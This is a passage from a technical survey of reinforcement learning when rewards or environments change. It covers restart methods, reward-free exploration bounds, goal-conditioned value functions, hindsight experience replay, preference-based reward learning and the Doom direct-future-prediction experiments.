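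Later work still uses restarts. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) gives a bound for a method that adjusts the policy directly and also restarts more often when the environment varies more. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) shows that restarting an existing bandit algorithm at fixed intervals matches the expected rate in the paper's own theorem, if the designer knows the budgets.

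The agent can instead forget old data gradually. In *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) estimate a model of the environment from only the most recent steps. They found that this can fail when transitions drift, because the estimated model can greatly exaggerate how long it takes to get from one state to another. To fix this, they have the agent consider a wider range of possible transitions.

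If only the reward changes, an agent with a model can keep what it has learned about transitions. RestartQ-UCB erases what it has learned about both rewards and transitions when it restarts, because its Q-values combine the two. Its bound doesn't distinguish between reward changes and transition changes either, since Δ adds them together.

### Restarts that erase less

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) criticizes RestartQ-UCB for erasing everything it has learned and for restarting on a schedule whether or not anything has changed, and proposes three remedies.

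A *partial restart* raises each learned Q-value only by the largest amount the true value could have changed. Suppose the agent in the corridor knows that no exit ever gives more than 10 and that rewards have moved by at most 3. A full restart would set the value of leaving by R to 10, while a partial one would raise it from 2 to 5. With a partial restart, the agent wastes less time on actions that can't have become good enough. The method needs the variation budgets, which Nonaka and colleagues admit are often unknown. If the designer sets very large budgets to be safe, partial restarts become almost the same as full ones.

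An agent using *adaptive restarts* restarts learning when it expects to gain reward by doing so. It records its total reward over three equally long periods: when it was first learning, when it was doing best, and now. Suppose these totals are 20, 100 and 80. If n such periods remain, continuing should yield 80n, while restarting should yield 20 in the first period and 100 in each later one. Restarting is therefore better if more than four periods remain. The agent needs to know only its reward per episode and the length of the run, but it can't detect a change that doesn't affect its current reward, such as the rise at R. Nonaka and colleagues also note that adaptive restarts would do worse than scheduled ones in some environments.

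A *selective restart* changes only some Q-values. When the agent returns to a state and action, it compares its new estimate with the one from its last visit, and may adjust the values of the steps that led there. The size of the adjustment is based on the limit on possible change used in partial restarts, so this method also needs the budgets. The adjustment rule is a heuristic with no proof.

Nonaka and colleagues tested these methods in small environments with five trials each. In randomly generated problems with five states, adaptive and partial restarts together cut dynamic regret by 74% relative to RestartQ-UCB. In a combination-lock task with rare rewards and abrupt changes, the same pair cut it by 45%, and selective restarts cut it by 91%. But the selective version used a different learning algorithm, RandomizedQ, so we can't tell how much of the 91% came from the restarts. Its advantage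 also began to shrink after several thousand episodes. The RestartQ-UCB variants performed best with a confidence setting that makes the bonus zero, which invalidates the proofs behind the original bound.

### The computing time for one small change

Dynamic regret measures how much reward an agent loses by not knowing what has changed. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, study how much computation it takes to work out the effects of a change the agent knows about. They start with a solved problem and change a single state-action pair, at most altering its reward and shifting some probability from one next state to another. They then ask how long it takes to update the optimal value of the starting state.

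In the worst case, the time needed to update the value after a change grows almost as fast as S × A × H, the number of states, actions and steps multiplied together. More exactly, no algorithm can guarantee an average time per change of order (SAH)^(1−c) for any fixed c above 0, even if a rough approximation of the value is enough. This assumes the *strong exponential time hypothesis*, a widely accepted conjecture about deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. It says that when the formula's clauses are long enough, no algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment of true and false to the variables.

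The proof uses a search problem about two collections of n sets. The task is to find out whether any set in the second collection lies inside a set in the first. If the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do this much faster than by comparing all n² pairs. Papadimitriou and Peng turn each set in the first collection into an action that takes the agent to a random member of that set. They then go through the second collection one set at a time, changing the transitions so that only members of the current set lead to a reward. The optimal value is high only if some set in the first collection contains the current one. An algorithm that could update this value quickly would therefore solve the search problem fast enough to contradict the hypothesis.

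The paper's abstract states the result for changes to transitions or rewards, but this hard instance changes only transitions, so the proof doesn't directly show that changes in reward alone are as hard. They may well be, since changing which states lead to a reward is much like changing what those states are worth.

The result means that no method is guaranteed to update the optimal value with little computation in every problem. If each action has only a few possible next states, solving the whole problem from scratch takes about S × A × H operations, so in the worst case an update saves almost no computation. Papadimitriou and Peng therefore suggest that restarting may be better than updating.

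Typical changes may take less computation than this, because many real problems have structure that the hard instance lacks. The authors write that a worst-case result is "never the last word". They also leave open the case in which a neural network or other function approximates the values, though they expect a similar result there. The theorem is compatible with the quick re-scoring of stored outcome forecasts, because it is about the value of the best policy. In the corridor, one multiplication updated only the value of the old policy, always walking left.

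If the only change is that new actions become available, an algorithm can provably keep the value approximately right in time that depends on H and the required accuracy but not on the number of states. New actions can only raise values, so the algorithm can ignore small increases until they add up.

### The data needed to prepare for any reward

An agent can also prepare in advance. In *reward-free exploration*, it explores without seeing any reward, then uses only the data it has collected to find a nearly optimal policy for a reward it receives later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced this setting and showed that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best value for every possible reward. It also proved that any method needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. A single reward known in advance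 requires about H²SA/ε².

For each state and step, their algorithm gives the agent an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then follows a random mixture of all these policies, counts the transitions, and uses the counts to plan once the real reward is known. It can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because they hardly affect the value of any policy.

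The extra factor of S arises because an agent that could face any reward needs to know, for each action, the probability of each next state. With one known reward, it needs only a single number per action, the average value of the next states. In the proof of the lower bound, an action leads to many states with nearly equal probabilities. A later reward can favour any subset of those states, so small errors in the probabilities can make the agent choose the wrong action.

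Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that reward-free exploration needs at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes when transitions can differ from step to step. An algorithm that Ménard and colleagues published in 2021 matches this bound, so the order is exact. Learning for one known reward needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes in the same setting.

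Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the extra factor as additional data that the agent collects upfront and then uses across later tasks. Based on these orders alone, an agent in an environment with 1,000 states would need about 1,000 times as much data to prepare for every reward as to learn one. Collecting new data for each reward would require the same total amount after about 1,000 rewards.

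But that alternative is often too pessimistic. Ridel and Cohen show that if the reward will come from a limited set fixed in advance, H³SA/ε² episodes are enough when ε is small, the same order as for one reward. Li and colleagues had reached this order in 2024, but only for much smaller ε. The set can be large, as long as its size grows no faster than a fixed power of S, A and H. A factory that knows which price lists it might face can therefore prepare for all of them with little extra data, whereas preparing for rewards that nobody has thought of takes much more.

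The gap also depends on the structure of the problem. In a *linear* problem, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of d known features. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* that d²H⁵/ε² episodes are enough to prepare for any such reward, and that even a single known reward can require d²H²/ε². In the worst case, knowing the reward therefore reduces the number of episodes needed only by powers of H, if at all.

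| | One known reward | Any reward |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entry for every state | H³SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| Linear in d known features | at least d²H²/ε² | at most d²H⁵/ε² |

The bound in the second row doesn't depend on the number of states, so preparing for any reward can be practical even in a huge environment if a few features describe it. If every state and action needs its own feature, d equals S × A and the linear bound is worse than the one for tables. The guarantee also covers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features.

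*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends near-optimal guarantees to a broad class of nonlinear models. In *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved that finding a nearly optimal policy is strictly harder when the agent has to discover the features itself than in a linear problem with known features. A neural network that learns from images usually has to discover its features.

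## Value functions that take the goal as an input

Reward-free exploration prepares for a new reward by collecting data. An agent that learns values can also prepare, by learning them for many goals at once. It learns Q(s, a, g), where g describes the goal, instead of Q(s, a), which holds values for only one goal. When the goal changes, the agent changes g and gets a different set of values. If it has already trained on the new goal, or on similar ones, it may need no further learning.

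In the corridor, g could be the pair of rewards at the two exits. In cell 5, a step left is worth 2.62 when L gives 4 and R gives 2. When L gives 1 instead, the same step is worth 1.62, because the best the agent can do afterwards is turn round and leave by R. Re-scoring the old policy's forecast gave only 0.66, because that forecast was for an agent that keeps walking left. A goal-conditioned Q-value is based on the best behaviour for its own goal, so it stays correct when the goal changes. However, the agent has to learn about many goals it may never be given.

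### One network for every goal

Before 2015, an agent that had to learn about many goals could keep a separate value function for each. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, proposed a single network that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. Its update is ordinary Q-learning with the goal added to every term:

Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + α [ R(s′, g) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g) ]

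In the simplest case, g is a state to reach, and R(s′, g) is 1 if s′ is that state and 0 otherwise. Reaching the goal ends the task, so the target for that transition is 1.

Each update needs a transition and a goal, which the agent can choose independently. Transitions don't depend on the goal, so a single transition can be used to train the values for every goal. Schaul and colleagues drew transitions and goals at random.

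Training on random goals works poorly when rewards are rare, according to *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In a maze with 1,000 cells, a random transition ends at a randomly chosen goal only about once in 1,000 updates. The other updates contain no reward and only pass on values the network already has.

Training can also become unstable, because the network bootstraps and generalizes across goals at the same time. To stabilize it, Schaul and colleagues lowered the learning rate or restricted the form of the output. In the restricted version, the network maps the state and action to one point and the goal to another. The value is γ raised to the power of the distance between these points, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

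Training can be faster when the true values are known for some states and goals. Schaul and colleagues put these values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They found a short list of numbers for each row and column, so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list approximated the value in the table. They then trained one network to predict the row lists from the state and another to predict the column lists from the goal. This was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly, because many goals share the same structure. For example, the agent must go through the same door to reach any goal in a given room.

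Their tests were small by current standards. In a two-room grid world, the bootstrapped network generalized well after training on about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs. It did much worse on goals in a part of the world that had contained no training goals. A network trained by supervised learning on goals in three of four rooms produced a policy that scored 24% on goals in the fourth, where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the best policy. In a separate test, however, a network already trained on one set of goals needed only 1,000 samples to do well on new ones, while a network starting from scratch needed 100,000.

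Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) note in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that this kind of generalization relies on the network's ability to interpolate. The Doom agent described earlier also depends on interpolation.

### Goals as weights on several objectives

A goal can also be a set of weights, such as today's prices. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) introduces Minecart, a game in which the agent drives to mines, digs up two kinds of ore and sells them at its base. The reward at each step is a vector r containing the amount of each ore sold and the amount of fuel used. The weights w specify how much each quantity currently matters.

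Their network takes the weights as an input and outputs a vector **Q**(s, a, w) for each action. The vector forecasts the discounted ore sales and fuel use, and its product with w is the Q-value. For each stored transition, the target is

r + γ **Q**(s′, a*, w)

where a* is the action in s′ with the highest product w · **Q**(s′, a*, w). The weights therefore have two jobs. As an input, they determine which behaviour the forecast assumes, and in the product, they determine how good the forecast outcome is. The method predicts outcomes, but like Q-learning it trains on its own later estimates.

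Abels and colleagues train the network on each sampled transition with two sets of reward weights, the current one to help it adapt and a random past one to stop it from forgetting. A normal replay buffer fills with experience collected under recent weights, which may contain little that is useful for the next ones, so they added a second buffer that keeps whole episodes with widely differing outcomes.

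The table shows the average regret per episode, so lower is better. The weights either jumped every 50,000 steps or moved steadily to a new target over ten episodes. All methods could use the current weights.

| | Jumps, normal buffer | Jumps, diverse buffer | Steady movement, normal buffer | Steady movement, diverse buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights not an input | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
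| Separate network for each stored policy | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Weights as input, trained on current and past weights | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| Weights as input, trained on current weights only | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| Weights as input, single-number output, past weights only | 0.338 | 0.308 | 0.435 | 0.430 |

Making the weights an input was not enough by itself. When the weights changed abruptly and the replay buffer was a standard one, a network that trained only on the current weights did worse than one that didn't receive them. Separate networks did well when they had 50,000 steps to learn each set of weights, but failed when the weights kept changing.

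The method in the last row, adapted from the 2015 method, barely improved on the baseline at best, partly because it outputs a single number. A version that also trained only on past weights but kept the vector output had a regret of 0.288 with jumps and a normal buffer, compared with 0.338 for the single-number version.

### Relabelling stored experience

Training on one transition with several sets of weights is a form of relabelling. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) compares it to replaying experience with different goals. After the reward formula changes, an agent can also relabel its replay buffer by replacing each old reward with the one the new formula gives.

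Suppose L gives a reward of 4, R gives 2, and the agent has settled on going left. Its buffer still contains three steps from an early walk to the right. The table shows how the agent could relabel those steps if the reward at R rose to 8, or if it were given one of two other goals, each with a reward of 1 for success.

| Stored step | Old reward | R rises to 8 | Goal: reach cell 5 | Goal: leave by L |
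|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 to cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 4 to cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 5 to exit R | 2 | 8 | (already finished) | 0 |

If the agent is told about the rise in reward at R, it can start adapting without taking a step. It replays the three transitions from last to first, with a learning rate of 1. Going right becomes worth 8 in cell 5, 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 in cell 4 and 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48 in cell 3. Going left from cell 3 is worth 3.24, so the agent now goes right there.

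Relabelling corrects the stored rewards but not the Q-values the agent computed from them, so the agent still has to replay the three steps. If it replayed them in the order they happened, it would need three passes, because each pass would carry the new value back only one cell.

The method must also be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the best action in the next state, whatever the agent did there. PPO learns from its current policy's behaviour, so it can't simply reuse an old buffer with new rewards.

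Relabelling requires the agent to compute the new reward from what it stored, so it can't help with the earlier example of rewarding quiet exits. It also requires a formula for the new reward, which the agent must first estimate if the change is unannounced.

Finally, the buffer must cover the behaviour that the new goal requires. The three steps above contain no reward for leaving by L, so the agent can't learn from them how to get there. After the rise at R, the agent would still go left from cells 1 and 2, because the buffer holds no steps to the right from those cells. Going right from cell 2 would be worth 5.83, compared with 3.6 for going left.

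### Hindsight experience replay

Relabelling can also help before the reward changes, when the agent rarely reaches its goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that starts with random actions will almost never reach the target.

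"Hindsight Experience Replay" stores each transition with the original goal and again with goals the agent actually reached. In one task, the agent flips one bit at a time to turn a row of bits into a target row. If an episode ends in a different row, the agent stores the episode a second time as if that row had been the target, which gives it an example of success. DQN alone solved the task with up to 13 bits, and DQN with hindsight replay solved it with up to 50. The method requires a reward formula that works for any goal and a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies.

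Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to its target. The underlying off-policy algorithm, DDPG, solved none of the tasks alone. With a bonus for visiting rare states, it made some progress on sliding. With hindsight replay, it solved all three almost perfectly, although half of the lifting task's training episodes started with the box already in the gripper.

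Drawing four or eight goals per transition from states that the agent reached later in the same episode worked best, while drawing goals at random from all past experience worked worst. Training on many goals helped even when the designer cared about only one. On a physical robot, the lifting policy first succeeded in two of five trials, then in all five after retraining with noise in the observations.

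Hindsight goals introduce a bias when outcomes depend on chance, as Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *GTRL*. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and A can't be reached from B. The agent can choose A as a hindsight goal for this action only if the action led to A. If it trains only on these goals, it will learn that the action always reaches A. Goals drawn from the whole dataset avoid this bias because they don't depend on what happened in the episode, but they did worst on the robot tasks.

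### When the reward itself is learned

In some systems the reward is a model that people keep correcting. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, show a teacher two short clips of the agent's behaviour and ask which is better. They then fit a network that assigns a reward to each step, so that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(total reward of clip 1) / [ exp(total reward of clip 1) + exp(total reward of clip 2) ]

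If the predicted totals are 3 and 2, the model predicts a 73% chance that the teacher will prefer the first clip. Retraining the model on more of the teacher's answers makes every reward in the buffer out of date. A 2017 method avoided this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which need much more experience. PEBBLE uses SAC, an off-policy algorithm, and relabels the whole buffer each time the reward model changes. It can do this because the model computes rewards from states and actions alone, and the buffer already contains both.

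On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO and gave it up to 2,100 answers. It needed more answers than PEBBLE to match PPO trained on the true reward. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers, so the researchers could measure success exactly.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling, because PEBBLE also first explores without a reward and chooses its questions differently from the older method. In a separate test on a four-legged robot that isolated the effect, adding relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding the initial exploration improved it further.

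The researchers also gave answers themselves, using 50 to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged one to wave a leg. Another simulated robot had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 answers were enough to make it use both.

### Larger datasets and deeper networks

Recent work mostly studies goals of the form "reach this state", often *offline*, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common recipe. The reward is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, so a state's value reflects how many steps away the goal is. Training goals are a mix of the current state, later states from the same trajectory and random states from the whole dataset.

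More data alone doesn't make such methods reliable. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The four simulated tasks were hard, and included moving eight cubes and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. No method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely with the cubes. Making the best network up to 35 times larger didn't fix this.

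Park and colleagues suspected that errors build up over long sequences of bootstrapped targets. To test this, they used a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They compared ordinary one-step targets with targets that add up 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping. Both networks fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step network's estimates were much further from the true values.

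Multi-step targets also helped on many of the large tasks. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, uses them and splits the way to a distant goal into subgoals. One version of SHARSA was the only method to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four.

Chowdhury and colleagues shorten the chain of estimates by joining two shorter paths at an intermediate state. If each join doubles the distance covered, a goal 1,000 steps away takes about ten rounds of updates instead of 1,000. But when outcomes are random, earlier versions of this method estimate the distance along the luckiest route. In one example, they give a distance of 2 steps when the correct discounted value corresponds to 6.4. Chowdhury and colleagues add ordinary one-step targets, which average over the possible outcomes. Their method had the highest average success rate of those they compared on 19 tasks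 from OGBench, a standard benchmark for offline goal-reaching.

Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, attribute poor results on long tasks partly to value networks that generalize wrongly across states and goals. Their method, which builds in assumptions about how values should generalize, did best on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets. The two papers use different sets of tasks, so their scores don't show which method is better.

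Much deeper networks have brought large gains when the agent can collect its own data. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used *contrastive* learning, in which the network learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states on other trajectories. The network's score for a goal reflects how likely the agent is to reach it, with later arrivals counting for less. The table shows how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal.

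| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid walks to a target | 13 | 649 |

On eight of ten tasks, the deeper networks beat all the earlier methods tested, including SAC with hindsight replay. Extra depth did not help the bootstrapping methods in the comparison. It also slows training. On the humanoid task, training took 11 hours, compared with about half an hour for SAC. On seven of the ten tasks, though, the deep network passed SAC's final score in less time than SAC needed to train. The gains mostly disappeared in offline training. In two of three OGBench environments, performance fell sharply as the networks grew from 4 to 64 layers.

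Depth also helped networks reach goals farther away than those in training. In one maze, Wang and colleagues trained only on goals within 3 units of the start and tested on more distant ones. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the hardest one.

But depth did not make up for missing data. In another test, a deep and a shallow network learned from the same experience, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow and explored little. An offline agent can't fill such gaps. As *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) notes, the dataset determines which states, actions and goals are available for learning.

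## Predicting measurements by regression and scoring them afterwards

A goal-conditioned Q-network can switch goals quickly, but its predictions still include the reward. The Doom agent described earlier predicts only changes in its measurements. Dosovitskiy and Koltun call this method *direct future prediction* (DFP). It is the clearest example of *supervised outcome prediction*, in which an agent learns to forecast outcomes by regression on what it later observed.

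### How direct future prediction works

The network takes in the current screen image, the current measurements (health, ammunition and number of kills) and a goal vector g, which gives the weight of each measurement in the agent's goal. For each possible action, it predicts how much every measurement will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. A step lasts 114 milliseconds, so the longest forecast covers 3.66 seconds. In the hardest tasks, the agent has eight controls, such as turning and shooting, which it can use in any combination, so there are 256 possible actions. The network makes 18 forecasts for each action, or 4,608 at every step.

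The agent's own play supplies the correct answers. If the agent shoots when its health is 60 and has a health of 45 after 32 steps, the correct 32-step health forecast for shooting was −15. Training minimizes the squared error over stored examples:

L(θ) = Σᵢ ‖ F(oᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ; θ) − fᵢ ‖²

Here F is the network and θ its weights, oᵢ is the image and measurements at one stored step, aᵢ is the action the agent took, gᵢ is its goal at the time, and fᵢ is the list of changes it then observed. Training uses no bootstrapping. The agent takes the action with the highest g · F(o, a, g).

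Most actions lead to much the same outcome over the next few seconds, so the differences between their outcomes are hard to learn. One branch of the network therefore predicts the average outcome over all actions, and another predicts how each action's outcome differs from that average. In one test, replacing the two branches with a single one cut the agent's score from 22.6 kills to 16.5.

The agent starts by acting at random and gradually does so less often. It keeps its last 20,000 steps in a replay buffer and trains on a random sample of 64 after every 64 new steps. The goal either stays fixed throughout training or changes at random from one episode to the next.

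### One choice under two goals

Suppose the agent faces a monster with a health kit behind it. The table gives invented forecasts for two actions. Only the forecasts at 8, 16 and 32 steps count towards the score, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The agent divides each measurement by its typical spread, which is 7.5 for ammunition, 30 for health and 1 for kills. The total for health after shooting is therefore (0.5 × −6 + 0.5 × −18 + 1 × −33) / 30 = −1.5.

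| | Shoot: change after 8, 16 and 32 steps | Shoot: total | Turn to the kit: change after 8, 16 and 32 steps | Turn to the kit: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | −3, −6, −10.5 | −2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Health | −6, −18, −33 | −1.5 | 0, 20, 20 | 1 |
| Kills | 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dosovitskiy and Koltun's usual goal gives ammunition and health a weight of 0.5 each and kills a weight of 1. Under this goal, shooting scores 0.5 × −2 + 0.5 × −1.5 + 1 × 3 = 1.25 and turning to the kit scores 1, so the agent shoots. If only health counts, shooting scores −1.5 and turning still scores 1, so the agent goes for the kit without any new learning.

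The example is simplified because it uses the same forecasts for both goals. Turning takes a ninth of a second, and the agent gains the 20 health only if it keeps walking towards the kit afterwards. An agent that usually fights would turn back and shoot, so an accurate forecast for turning would leave out the health from the kit. The network takes the goal as an input because the forecasts depend on the agent's policy, which changes with the goal.

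### The Doom experiments

Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested DFP in four scenarios, with episodes of at most one minute. In the first two, the agent loses health steadily and has to collect health kits, either in a square room or in a maze that also contains poison. In the two battle scenarios, monsters attack it in a maze while it looks for health and ammunition.

They compared DFP with DQN and with A3C, which learns values by bootstrapping and uses them to adjust a policy directly. They trained each method three times, for 50 million steps each time. In the battles, the reward for DQN and A3C combined the same three measurements with the same weights. The table shows the average health or number of kills at the end of an episode.

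| | Room (health) | Maze (health) | First battle (kills) | Second battle (kills) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 89.1 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| A3C | 97.5 | 59.3 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| DFP | 97.7 | 84.1 | 33.5 | 16.5 |

An early neural version of successor features reached a health of only 4.6 in the room. But it took ten days to run about 10 million steps, which was too slow for the researchers to tune it properly, so this result is weak evidence about successor features in general.

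DFP also won a 2016 competition in which agents fought each other on maps they had not seen. It beat the runner-up by more than 50%, although the runner-up used extra information from the game engine during training. *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018), a report on the contest, also notes that the agent's goal could be changed without retraining.

The forecasts were less robust to changes in the environment. An agent trained in the first battle maze scored 33.6 there but only 3.9 when the walls had new textures. Training with 90 sets of textures raised the score on unseen textures to 22.6.

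In this textured maze, Dosovitskiy and Koltun also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Measurements predicted | All six time offsets | Only 32 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Health, ammunition and kills | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| Kills only | 10.3 | 5.0 |

They conclude that several measurements at several times make a better training signal than a single reward. The result for the time offsets supports this, but the result for the measurements has another possible explanation. An agent that predicts only kills can choose actions only by their predicted effect on kills. Ammunition it picks up now may lead to a kill ten seconds later, which is beyond its longest forecast. An agent that also predicts ammunition, and gives it a weight of its own, picks it up anyway.

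### What happened when the goal changed

Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained three versions of the agent in the first battle scenario. One always had the usual goal. For the other two, they drew a random weight for each measurement at the start of every episode, from 0 to 1 for one agent and from −1 to 1 for the other. They then tested all three agents on the same five goals.

| Goal at test time (weights for ammunition, health, kills) | Result | Trained on one goal | Random weights, 0 to 1 | Random weights, −1 to 1 |
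|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual goal (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Kills | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| Kills only (0, 0, 1) | Kills | 11.5 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Health only (0, 1, 0) | Health | 2.7 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| Avoid killing (1, 1, −1) | Health | −2.0 | 4.4 | 83.6 |
| Use up ammunition (−1, 0, 0) | Ammunition | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Training on random goals cost little. On the usual goal, these agents made 6% and 14% fewer kills than the specialist.

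When only health counted, the specialist ended with 2.7 health, although it had kept 97.0 while pursuing its usual goal. Policy dependence can explain this. The specialist had only observed what happens when it keeps fighting, so it forecast outcomes as if it would continue to fight. Choosing the action with the highest forecast health at each step produces a different policy, which those forecasts don't describe. The goal input also never varied during the specialist's training, so a new goal vector may also have distorted the forecasts in arbitrary ways. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

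When the goal was to avoid kills, performance depended heavily on the range of goals used in training. An agent trained only with positive weights ended with 4.4 health, while one also trained with negative weights ended with 83.6, had more ammunition left and killed nothing. Prediction is therefore only partly separate from reward. A designer can change the weights without retraining, but the forecasts are reliable only for goals similar to those the agent has practised.

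Policy dependence doesn't explain everything in the table. All three agents made more kills under the usual goal than when only kills counted, and kept more health than when only health counted. The two trained on random goals ended with 96.9 and 94.3 health under the usual goal, compared with 77.8 and 69.6 when only health counted. The likely reason is that the agent can forecast only 3.66 seconds ahead. Killing a monster protects its health for the rest of the minute, but most of that benefit comes later than the forecast reaches. The usual goal probably works better because its weights make up for consequences the agent can't forecast. Someone has to choose such weights well, and the best ones for a new goal may not be the obvious ones.

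### How much of the advantage was due to the baselines

Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with stronger baselines in *TD or not TD*, and the large gap in the battle scores shrank. They let A3C sum 20 observed rewards before bootstrapping, instead of 5, and gave its network the measurements as well as the image. They also tested Q-learning with 20-step targets and a simplified DFP that predicts the sum of a single scalar reward over several horizons.

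| | First battle (kills) | Second battle (kills) |
|---|---|---|
| A3C in the original comparison | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| A3C in the repeat | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Q-learning with 20-step targets | 32.4 | 16.0 |
| DFP in the original comparison | 33.5 | 16.5 |
| Simplified DFP with a scalar reward | 35.9 | 17.5 |

The new agents trained for 60 million steps instead of 50 million, and their scores come from the best point in each run, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Even so, DFP had hardly any lead over well-tuned Q-learning, so much of its sixfold lead over A3C in the first battle came from how the baseline was set up.

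The scalar version did as well as the original, so Amiranashvili and colleagues conclude that DFP doesn't depend on splitting the reward into measurements. The scalar reward may have included health and ammunition as well as kills, as the rewards for the original baselines did. That would reconcile this result with the earlier test, in which predicting only kills halved the score. The agent would need to be guided by all three measurements but wouldn't need to predict each one separately. Separate predictions are useful because they let the agent change its goal. If only health counts, an agent that predicts one scalar total can't recover the health part of it.

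Predicting further ahead does not easily fix the agent's short-sightedness. The simplified version got worse when it predicted more than 32 steps ahead, probably because sums of rewards over longer periods are noisier targets.

### Goals that fixed weights cannot express

Somebody has to choose the measurements before training, so DFP can't handle a reward that depends on something nobody thought to measure, such as the one for quiet exits. Dosovitskiy and Koltun suggest, as future work, learning the features from the images instead. The other limits they list include the agent's lack of memory and its fixed set of discrete actions.

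In principle the goal can be any function of the predicted changes, but the experiments all use weighted sums. Other goals are harder because regression with squared error learns only the average outcome, which is enough for a weighted sum but not for every goal. Suppose the agent has 60 health and can choose between two actions. With the first it will certainly lose 40, and with the second it will lose either 80 or nothing, with equal probability. The average loss is 40 for both, so any weighted sum rates their effects on health equally. But the second action kills the agent half the time. If the goal is to survive, the agent has to know the probabilities of different outcomes as well as the average.

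Ellefsen and Torresen (2019), in *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, avoid part of this problem by letting the weights change during play. They reused the predictor that Dosovitskiy and Koltun had trained on weights from −1 to 1, without retraining it, and added a small network that takes the current ammunition, health and kills and outputs a weight for each. Nobody knows the correct weights, so they trained this network by *neuroevolution*, repeatedly testing a population of networks in the game, keeping the best and changing them at random.

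In the original battle, the evolved goals did no better than the usual goal. Ellefsen and Torresen then made the game harder. Monsters had twice as much health, and the agent started with 10% health and no ammunition and lost 100 points for dying. The usual goal now made the agent too aggressive. A hand-written rule that made it look for health and avoid killing whenever its health was below 50% did better, and the evolved goals did significantly better than the rule. They made the agent collect ammunition first and attack once it had some.

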